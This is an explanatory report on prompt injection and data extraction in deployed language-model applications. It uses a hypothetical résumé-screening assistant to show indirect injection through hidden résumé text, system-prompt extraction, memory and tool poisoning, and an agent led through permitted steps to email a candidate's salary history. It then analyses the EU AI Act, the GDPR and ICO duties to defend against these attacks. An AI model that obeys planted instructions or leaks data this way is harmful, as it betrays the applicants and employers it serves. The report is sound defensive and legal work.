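# Detecting prompt injection and data extraction in deployed language-model applications: the methods and the legal duty

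## What the attacks are and why language models are open to them

A large language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model application is a product or service that sends text to such a model and uses the reply, such as a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that reads and answers email. Prompt injection is an attack in which an attacker adds text to the model's input, and that text changes what the application does. Data extraction is a related attack that makes the application disclose text it should withhold, such as its own instructions, a customer's file or a passage the model memorised during training.

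The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, puts prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, told a security conference in June 2026 that nobody had yet solved the problem at a fundamental level (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### How an application builds the context

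Before each reply, the application assembles everything the model will read, which engineers call the context. According to the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the context normally begins with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, followed by the user's message. Many applications also search a store of documents and add the passages that look relevant. The context may also include results from other software and notes the application has kept from earlier sessions.

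The model can reply with a tool call instead of an answer for a person to read. A tool call is a request that software do something, such as search a database or send an email. The application carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. An agent is an application that repeats this loop until it completes a task. Fogel thinks tool calls have increased the danger because a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of actions.

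A hypothetical recruitment assistant reads 50,000 documents a month, searches a candidate database and drafts emails. When a recruiter asks which of this week's applicants suit a vacancy, the application combines its system prompt, the recruiter's question and the text of the résumés, and sends them to the model. The model may first reply with a tool call that searches the database, and later with one that drafts an invitation to interview. By then the context contains text from the developer, the recruiter and many strangers, all in one sequence of tokens.

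*On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark study of prompt injection, sets out the intended order of authority among these writers, in which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in third-party content. A third party's document may supply facts and even guidance on the task, but it has no authority to change it. Untrusted content is any text in the context whose author the application should not take instructions from. For the recruitment assistant, that means every résumé, and the assistant cannot leave the résumés out because its job is to read them.

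### The attack families

In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions to make the application act against its intended use. The attacker needs only access to the input box. Someone with a login to the recruitment assistant might try to retrieve candidate records they are not authorized to see, or to make the assistant ignore the employer's assessment rules.

In indirect prompt injection, the instructions sit in a document, web page or other data that the application reads later. The attacker may never interact with the application, and NIST points out that the victim is often the application's user. An applicant could hide a line in a résumé to gain a better ranking. A more ambitious attacker could try to make the assistant use its tools to look up other candidates and copy their details into a draft email. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of defences for résumé screening, traces all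 such cases to untrusted candidate text reaching the channel that carries instructions, however the text is hidden.

Context extraction gets an application to disclose its system prompt, its retrieved documents or another person's data. An attacker can attempt it directly or through a planted document. NIST cites research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. An attacker might get the recruitment assistant to disclose its scoring criteria, which would help the next applicant game them, or a rival candidate's salary history, whose disclosure would be a personal-data breach.

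Training-data extraction targets the model itself, making it reproduce text it memorised during training. Larger models are more prone to exact reproduction, according to NIST, and attackers who already know part of a text can recover more of it. If the recruitment assistant's provider trained the model further on past applications, those applicants' details may be recoverable. If the provider used a general model without further training, the exposure is mainly of data the model's developer collected.

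Perturbed inputs are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often in ways a person cannot see, to make the model or a detector err. For example, a few changed characters in a résumé that looks ordinary to a recruiter might lead the model to misread a qualification or a detector to miss an injection. The technical literature calls these inputs adversarial examples, as does *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing in support of the EU AI Act. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately, and its term "confidentiality attack" covers the extraction of both training data and system prompts.

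Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the words interchangeably. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get forbidden content out of the model, such as instructions for making a drug. Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who take it to mean jailbreaking often dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor and not their problem. But a recruitment assistant that refuses to write a dangerous recipe could still disclose its candidate database. The two categories do overlap, since NIST classes jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack and notes that an injected document can carry one.

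### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and in an SQL injection a visitor to a website types a fragment of SQL into a form. If the site pastes the fragment into its own query, the database runs it. Applications prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they fix the structure of the query first and supply the visitor's text separately, so the database can never treat the text as a command.

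In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C warns against expecting a cure for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, and the lasting fixes for older injection flaws all enforce that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark which parts are data, or try to detect attacks. In David C's view, each of these methods tries to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the problem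 to English itself, which lacks a grammar like SQL's that lets a parser tell code from data, and to training, which teaches models to follow instructions wherever they occur.

David C prefers another comparison, the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on its computers. According to UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* lecture notes, the company had a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to the billing file because it recorded each customer's usage there. Customers could also tell it where to save debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The system's check passed because the compiler had permission to write to that file, even though the customer didn't, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

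A deputy is a program that acts for others using its own powers, and it is confused when someone with fewer powers gets it to use those powers on their behalf. Ordinary software can prevent this by having the user send permission for a particular file along with the request, so that the program uses only that permission. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no equivalent remedy exists inside the model, and therefore advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, chiefly through limits on privileges outside the model. Where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the advice is to reconsider using a language model.

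That argument rests on how the technology works, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) turned it into a proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a given token yields the same numbers whoever wrote it. Suppose an ideal classifier had to tell trusted text from untrusted text using only the model's internal representation, with equal amounts of each. Its lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation are, from 0 if they coincide to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the classifier would still be wrong 1% of the time. Words like "you" and "should" appear in both system prompts and résumés, so the representations overlap somewhat and the error rate cannot be zero.

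The last two steps of the proof are that untrusted tokens feed into the same computation that decides on refusals and tool calls, and that finite training cannot guarantee the same behaviour across unlimited rewordings. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working solely inside this shared pipeline is guaranteed to prevent every attack.

The result is narrower than it may sound. The overlap is close to obvious for single words, but for the deeper layers of the network, where the model has already mixed in position and surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume it and do not derive it. The proof also does not show how often a good model will fail, which is what a defender most wants to know. It does not apply to designs that enforce a separation, such as those with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or with external software that decides which tool calls may go ahead.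 Adding such software does not require a new kind of model.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a text, and found that the text's style affected this more than the label the application had put on it. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion about the source was lowest to 70% where it was highest. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but create no hard security boundary, and these results help to explain why.

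### What is known from real recruitment

Recruitment is one of the few fields with figures on prompt injection in real use. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company, for text that a machine extracts but a person cannot see. They flagged 2,030, or about 1%. In one of their two datasets, the flagged share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

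More than 90% of the hidden passages were keywords, such as lists of skills, with no instruction. Some dated from 2019, before screening with language models was common. Zhang and colleagues count these passages as injections, but the stricter definition excludes them because it requires instructions. An employer will want to know about them under either definition.

The 1% figure is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues call it a lower bound, but by their own estimate about 14% of the detector's flags were false alarms. They also checked 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found nothing hidden, which is still compatible with hidden text in up to 3% of cleared résumés. Companies' own figures vary too. The staffing company ManpowerGroup told The Independent that it had found hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés scanned with its new AI system, while the hiring platform Greenhouse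 put its figure at 1%.

Zhang's team chose on ethical grounds not to test whether the hidden text worked. Kingery (2026) reports in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* that some applicants may not have known the text was there, because they had used a template that already contained it.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, using synthetic résumés in pools of ten. When all ten candidates were equally qualified and one résumé carried an added instruction, that résumé rose an average of about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 places with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage shrank as more candidates added instructions, and with DeepSeek it nearly disappeared once about 80% had done so. Baxi and colleagues describe injection as weaker on average when candidates differ in quality. However, their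 largest gain occurred in a pool of this kind, where an instruction lifted less experienced candidates by 6.5 places with DeepSeek, enough to pass stronger ones. They tested only one job description and two models, neither of them recent, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems.

### Five functions and two rates

Article 15 of the EU AI Act calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes recruitment systems. Preventing an attack means stopping it from taking effect, for instance by stripping invisible text from a résumé before the model reads it. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines detecting as identifying an attack or an attempted one. Responding comes next, when the assistant holds the document back and alerts a member of staff. Resolving means removing the cause and repairing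 the damage, which here could include re-ranking the candidates whom the attack pushed down. The draft defines controlling as limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time, so a rule that no email is sent without a recruiter's approval would count.

A detector is a component that labels an input, output or action as a suspected attack. Its detection rate, which research papers often call recall, is the share of attacks it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much without the other. Zhang and colleagues ran three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct, which works out to a false-positive rate above 90%. PromptGuard wrongly flagged only about six résumés, but it caught just five of the 100.

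A detector's alarms are also less reliable when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1% of the recruitment assistant's 50,000 monthly documents contain hidden text, and that its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Each month it would catch 450 of the 500 documents, miss 50 and raise 495 false alarms. If the employer cares only about hidden instructions, there might be 50 such documents a month. The same detector would then catch 45 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, or eleven for every real find. Willison regards even a 95% detection rate as a failing grade in web security, where an attacker who fails can try again. Making a detector more sensitive can raise that rate but usually brings more false alarms, and in recruitment each false alarm flags an applicant who may have done nothing wrong.

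## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a product-safety law for artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024. It prohibits a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems and puts much lighter duties on most others. Its rule on attacks, Article 15(5), covers only high-risk systems, does not mention prompt injection and does not apply until December 2027.

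### Who must comply, and from when

A system can be high-risk under Article 6(2) because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk under Article 6(1) because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under other EU law, as many medical devices do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places any agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates in point 4(a) of Annex III, whatever its maker calls it. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people. Ranking applicants is profiling, so the recruitment assistant is high-risk.

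Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. If an employer buys the recruitment assistant from a software company, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. An employer that builds its own assistant is both. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes a provider, for example by setting a general office chatbot to rank applicants.

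The chatbot's original maker must then provide documentation, details of known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start if its own materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, even if its terms of service contain a disclaimer.

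The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The postponement covers both providers' and deployers' duties.

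Systems already on the market before their compliance date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles), this exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale. Further units can be sold without extra obligations as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

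In December 2026, neither the software company nor the employer has a duty under Article 15 to defend the recruitment assistant against attack, although data-protection law already applies. If the software company launches the assistant before 2 December 2027 and never changes its design significantly, the Article 15 duty may never arise. But most language-model products change before long, and replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. An employer that signs a contract now would do better to include the Article 15 requirements in it than to wait for them to become legally binding.

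### Article 15(5), phrase by phrase

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Article 15(4), which covers errors and faults, requires only that systems be "as resilient as possible". Read literally, Article 15(5) would set an absolute standard for attacks, stricter than the one for accidents. No language-model application could meet that standard if David C of the NCSC is right that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

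Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, and recital 74 ties that level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act into questions for providers of recruitment systems, cites the recital alongside the article as guidance for answering them. The Act therefore probably requires a provider to show that its defences match current good practice, so a single successful attack would not by itself prove a breach.

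An applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé is clearly an unauthorised third party. A recruiter with a valid login who types instructions to open restricted records is a harder case, because the employer has authorised the recruiter to use the system, though not in that way. Gardhouse and colleagues take the article to cover deliberate subversion by users as well as by outsiders. An applicant might also use a template without knowing that it contains hidden text. Recital 76 describes the attackers as malicious, which this applicant is not. The incident therefore fits better under Article 15(4), which covers faults that arise when a system interacts with people, although the recruitment assistant needs the same filter for both applicants.

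The second sentence of Article 15(5) requires technical solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Unlike Article 15(4), it does not mention organisational measures, so a provider that relied only on a usage policy and staff training would probably not comply.

The third sentence lists attacks specific to AI and requires, "where appropriate", measures for all five functions, from preventing to controlling. A detector performs only one of these functions. "Where appropriate" lets a provider leave out a measure that has no purpose in its system, though how much leeway it gives is open to dispute.

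The list has five entries:

- **Data poisoning** is manipulation of the training data. Someone might slip invented hiring records into the data that the software company uses to train the assistant's ranking.
- **Model poisoning** is tampering with pre-trained components, such as a downloaded model on which the company builds.
- **Adversarial examples or model evasion** are inputs designed to make the model err, like the résumé with a few altered characters.
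- **Confidentiality attacks** have no description in the article. Extracting past applicants' details from the model would be one.
- **Model flaws** have none either, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticise the term as vague.

### Whether the article covers prompt injection

The list of attacks in Article 15(5) does not mention prompt injection, and what a provider has to build depends partly on which sentence covers it. The opening sentence easily does, since an applicant who injects an instruction is exploiting a vulnerability to change the system's output. Nolte and colleagues read the list as non-exhaustive and treat jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), a catalogue of the risks implied by Articles 9 to 15, likewise has an entry for cyberattacks in general,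 separate from its entries for confidentiality attacks and model poisoning. But the third sentence ties the five functions to the attacks on the list. If only the opening sentence covered prompt injection, a provider would still owe appropriate technical solutions against it, but could argue that the article does not require all five functions.

That argument fails if prompt injection also fits one of the listed terms. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 helps to test whether it fits each term, although a standard cannot change what the law means.

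The Act's phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" seems to describe planted instructions. One objection is that a model which obeys an instruction has made no mistake in the usual sense, because developers train models to obey instructions. Another is that engineers normally reserve "adversarial example" for a small alteration, and the draft defines it that way. However, the Act's phrase also includes model evasion, which the draft defines as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. That definition covers a résumé whose planted instruction moves its author up four places in a ranking.

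The entry on confidentiality attacks covers injections that disclose information, but not those that only change a ranking. The draft's definition extends to "system prompts or embedded instructions", so it covers an attacker who gets the recruitment assistant to reveal its scoring criteria. It probably also covers the disclosure of another candidate's file. The draft doesn't list such a file among its examples, but it introduces them with "for instance", and the file is at least as sensitive.

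The draft also extends data poisoning to data that a system retrieves or processes while in use, although the Act limits the term to training data. Under the draft's reading, a résumé planted in the candidate database would count as data poisoning. This is the weakest of the readings because it goes beyond the Act's wording. Treating the model's inability to separate instructions from data as a "model flaw" fits the text better, but that term is so vague that it could cover almost any weakness.

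These readings make it hard to argue that prompt injection falls outside Article 15(5), and the article's mention of model evasion is a reasonable basis for applying all five functions to prompt injection. A provider that planned for fewer would be relying on a narrow reading of a law that nobody has yet enforced. The Commission could settle the matter before a court does, because the amended Article 96 requires it to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15.

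### The duties around Article 15

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, covering both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Researchers have already found hidden text in about 1% of one company's résumés, so the provider of a recruitment assistant could hardly call injection unforeseeable. Under Article 9(3), however, the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information.

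The technical documentation under Article 11 must show that the system meets the requirements, in enough detail for an authority to assess it. Annex IV of the Act sets the minimum contents. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, and the amending regulation extends this option to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. The recruitment assistant's provider would record in the documentation which attacks it considered, what it did about each and how it tested the result.

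Article 13 requires instructions for use that give the deployer the expected level of cybersecurity and the known or foreseeable conditions that could lower it. According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Article 13(3) and Annex IV together require information on security metrics and their limitations, but they do not prescribe a metric. The most useful information for an employer would be the detection rate and false-positive rate of the assistant's injection filter on real résumés, and a list of the file types the filter cannot read.

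Many providers depend on a language model that another company runs. The amended Article 25(4) requires a written agreement in which that supplier commits to give the provider the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open. Breaching this duty can now lead to the same fines as breaching the provider's main obligations, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

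Deployers have fewer duties than providers. They must use the system according to its instructions, monitor its operation and keep its logs. Gardhouse and colleagues worry about applying such light duties to agents, because the deployer often chooses which tools the agent can reach and with what permissions. The employer that connects the recruitment assistant to its email account may have more influence over the damage an injection causes than the company that built the assistant.

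A provider may also be able to show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A system that meets that law's conditions counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

### Systems and models outside the high-risk class

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Other systems mainly face the duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and marking synthetic content. Nannini and colleagues compare nine kinds of agent, most of them built as a language model that calls tools, and find that their legal treatment depends on their purpose. An agent that screens CVs must meet all the high-risk requirements. A personal assistant that reads a user's email, drafts replies and books travel faces mainly Article 50, even though it regularly reads text from strangers and can act on it. Any legal reason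 to defend such an assistant against injection has to come from other laws.

The one recent exception to this gap is the Act's prohibition, since 2 December 2026, of systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system that was not intended for this but could foreseeably do it is also prohibited unless its provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, these should withstand foreseeable attempts at circumvention, and examples include guardrails on prompts and abuse detection. This is close to a legal duty to resist jailbreaks, and it applies to systems in every risk class. A recruitment assistant that handles only text is unlikely to be affected.

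The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest of these rules apply to models with systemic risk, which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and others that the Commission designates. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

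These duties affect the recruitment assistant only indirectly. The cybersecurity duty is mainly about preventing theft of the model, and the adversarial testing is meant to find systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice for these models lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An applicant who cheats a résumé screener poses a far smaller risk than these. According to recital 41 of the amending regulation, adherence to the code does not give a presumption of conformity, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that it does.

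Article 53 is more useful to the assistant's provider. It requires the maker of any general-purpose model to give companies that build on it a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations, which could include how often the model follows planted instructions. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the article specifies so little that a model maker can in practice satisfy it with general caveats, and the companies downstream have few ways to demand more.

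A software company that trains such a model further on its own résumés would not normally become a model provider. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at more than a third of the compute used for the original training. The guidelines do not bind courts, but few companies that adapt a large model would use close to that much compute.

### The draft standard

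A harmonised standard would make Article 15(5) much more concrete. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The candidate for AI cybersecurity is prEN 18282, which CEN-CENELEC circulated in May 2026. It is written for high-risk systems, but providers of other systems can use it too.

According to its contents list, the provider first describes the system's circumstances and assets, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The clause on measures lists the attacks in the same order as Article 15(5), with the same five functions under each. The testing clause covers adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria.

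Threats to generative models, including large language models, have a separate clause at the end of the measures. It runs to about a page, whereas data poisoning and confidentiality attacks each get two pages or more, and it has no subheadings for the five functions. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection clearly, but providers may want the detail that older attacks receive. Nannini and colleagues, working from January 2026 drafts, found one piece of practical guidance on agents, namely that an agent that only needs to read email should not have permission to send or delete it.

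The draft also lets a provider use another measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable" and justify the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense because no technique reliably stops prompt injection, and the draft acknowledges that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. But it conflicts with the draft's stated aim of giving objective criteria for whether a solution is adequate, because two providers could follow the same clause, justify very different defences and both claim conformity.

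The public enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to its catalogue entry. The outcome is not publicly established as of early December 2026, so providers should assume that the text is still a draft and gives no presumption of conformity. The catalogue lists a later formal vote, but it might not take place. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that delayed AI standards could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry. According to Nannini and colleagues, this applies to the six most delayed drafts, with a target of late 2026. If prEN 18282 is one of them, comments from the summer, including any on its short clause about language models, cannot be addressed until the second edition.

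Even a published cybersecurity standard would not be enough alone, because it relies on others in the same series, such as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft for Article 9 that went to enquiry in the same month. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, is further ahead. Its approval vote closed in June 2026, but CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry still marked it as not harmonised. An international guide, ISO/IEC 27090, discusses prompt injection and was close to publication in spring 2026, but it contains no binding requirements, and following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

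### How well the list fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the list in Article 15(5) suits agents badly. Its entries describe tampering with data, a model or an input at a single point. An attacker who hijacks an agent may instead have it carry out a plan over many steps, each harmless on its own. For example, the injected résumé makes the recruitment assistant copy a rival's salary history into an email, using only actions the assistant is allowed to take.

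The same paper gives part of the reply. Article 9 requires the provider to look for foreseeable misuse of the whole system throughout its life, which can include a chain of permitted actions, and Article 13 requires the provider to warn the deployer about it. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a partial remedy. Article 9 leaves out risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce through design or information, and the provider can pass on only what the model's maker has disclosed. The remedy works fairly well for the salary example, because the chain is easy to foresee and the provider could block it by requiring a recruiter's approval before any email is sent. It works less well for combinations of tools that nobody foresaw or that the employer added later.

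Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 15 itself requires more. (They cite the cybersecurity paragraph as 15(4), but it is 15(5) in the adopted text.) They reason that if an agent must be resilient against people who try to alter its use, its actions must never exceed the access rights of the person it is working for, and software outside the model must enforce that limit. A system prompt instruction not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The agent should have no means of deleting them. This is close to David C's advice on the confused deputy, and it deals with the chain of harmless steps by making one of the steps impossible.

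The Act does not mention privileges, so this is an inference from its purpose, and a provider could contest it. It is still persuasive, because instructions to the model are the kind of defence that injection defeats. It is less certain that the final standard will adopt it. Nannini and colleagues note that the main surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late for the January drafts, and they cite a prediction by The Future Society, a policy institute, that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. *Regulating AI Agents* has three authors, two of whom work at that institute, so the prediction and the legal criticism are not independent. The paper by Nannini and colleagues also predates the text that went to enquiry in May 2026, which may differ from the January drafts.

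## General security and data-protection duties in the EU and the UK

Other laws already require someone to defend the recruitment assistant, although the AI Act will not do so until December 2027. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart apply to almost every application that handles information about people. NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, covers organisations in certain sectors, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act will add duties for digital products. None of these laws mentions prompt injection, so how they apply to it depends on their general wording and how regulators read it.

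### GDPR Article 32 and its UK counterpart

Article 32 of the EU GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, which includes storing or reading it. The UK GDPR, the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, has an almost identical article. Both require technical and organisational measures that ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". To set that level, an organisation considers the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article's examples of suitable measures include regularly testing whether the defences work.

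The duty binds both the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For the recruitment assistant, the employer is normally the controller and the software company is its processor, so both must secure the assistant. Unlike Article 15 of the AI Act, Article 32 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. A company that offers an email assistant must therefore protect the messages the assistant reads, even though the AI Act barely regulates such a system.

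Article 32 requires organisations to consider the risk of unauthorised disclosure in particular. If a planted résumé makes the assistant email a rival's salary history to a stranger, that is an unauthorised disclosure, whatever technique caused it. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has come close to saying so. The ICO's *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) lists indirect prompt injection among the main risks. It includes tool poisoning under that heading, in which the attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool that an agent uses.

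The same post also covers the security duty under the UK GDPR. It says that organisations whose AI tools process high-risk personal data should have safeguards against "AI-targeting attacks" and a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people. Although this is a blog post and not formal guidance, an employer would find it hard to claim after May 2026 that it had not been warned.

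A duty to address data extraction has firmer support. The ICO's *Information security and integrity*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems, treats a failure to assess security risks before launch as a possible breach of Article 32. It calls for measures against two attacks on training data. In model inversion, an attacker who already knows something about a person uses the model to infer more. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a person's data was in the training set. The toolkit also recommends limiting how many queries one person can make and checking for long series of queries from a single source, but it does not mention prompt injection.

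An injection that only improves a candidate's ranking is a harder case, because it discloses nothing. In its general guidance on AI security, the ICO notes that adversarial examples may fall outside data protection law if they compromise only the system and involve no personal data. But a ranking of applicants is personal data about every person in it, and Article 32 also covers unlawful alteration. In the same guidance, the ICO treats misclassifying people as an accuracy concern, especially where it affects significant decisions about them. An employer should therefore assume that Article 32 covers ranking attacks too, although this is an inference.

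The ICO has so far published early thoughts and questions about AI agents. In its report on agentic AI, it states that organisations are responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO's list of designs that increase risk includes agents connected to databases they do not need and agents that nobody can monitor or stop. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* highlights another risk from the report, that an attacker could insert malicious information into an agent's memory. An instruction planted there could influence sessions long after the attack.

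The ICO will probably set out more detailed expectations. It collected evidence on AI agents between 8 October and 20 November 2026, which will inform its guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 separate requests, five of which concern data security. For example, the ICO asked how companies record which agent took which action and how they prevent anyone from altering those records unnoticed. The ICO also conceded that policy alone cannot solve many of the problems with agents.

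For the recruitment assistant, Article 32 already requires the employer and the software company to protect candidates' files against planted instructions, in proportion to the harm a leak would do.

### When the model itself contains personal data

Article 32 protects personal data, so it covers a trained model only if the model contains some. A model is a large set of numbers, which are not obviously information about a person. Ireland's data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree on common interpretations, to address the question. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (EDPB, 2024) says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Its numbers may have "absorbed" information that someone can later extract, so authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

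A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used to train it, the likelihood of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. Both likelihoods depend on the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the time and money needed and the technology available. A model built to supply personal data about the people in its training set cannot be anonymous.

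An authority may demand less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one open to the public, because nobody knows who will try to extract data from a public model or how. The EDPB also notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may reduce what queries reveal without reducing the risk from people who have direct access to the model. A software company that filters names out of the assistant's replies would therefore still have to consider what happens if somebody copies the model.

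The controller has to supply the evidence, including its design choices, its tests and their results. Authorities should look at how widely, how often and how well it tested the model, for instance for regurgitation, where the model repeats training data in its output. But successful tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Thorough tests from 2024 are therefore little evidence that a provider's model resists a technique published in 2026.

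If the model is not anonymous, the GDPR, including Article 32, applies to storing and running it. A company that deploys another company's model should also check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, in more detail where the risk is higher. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to operating the model itself, but it still applies to personal data that the application handles in use, such as résumés, which an employer must still protect.

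The opinion guides EU authorities and does not bind the ICO, but the ICO's own guidance is similar. Under that guidance, companies that train models and supply them to others should assess whether the models contain personal data or could reveal it under attack. They remain responsible for that risk even when it arises from how a client deploys the model. The ICO adds that monitoring for attacks is harder when the client receives the whole model than when it queries one that the supplier runs.

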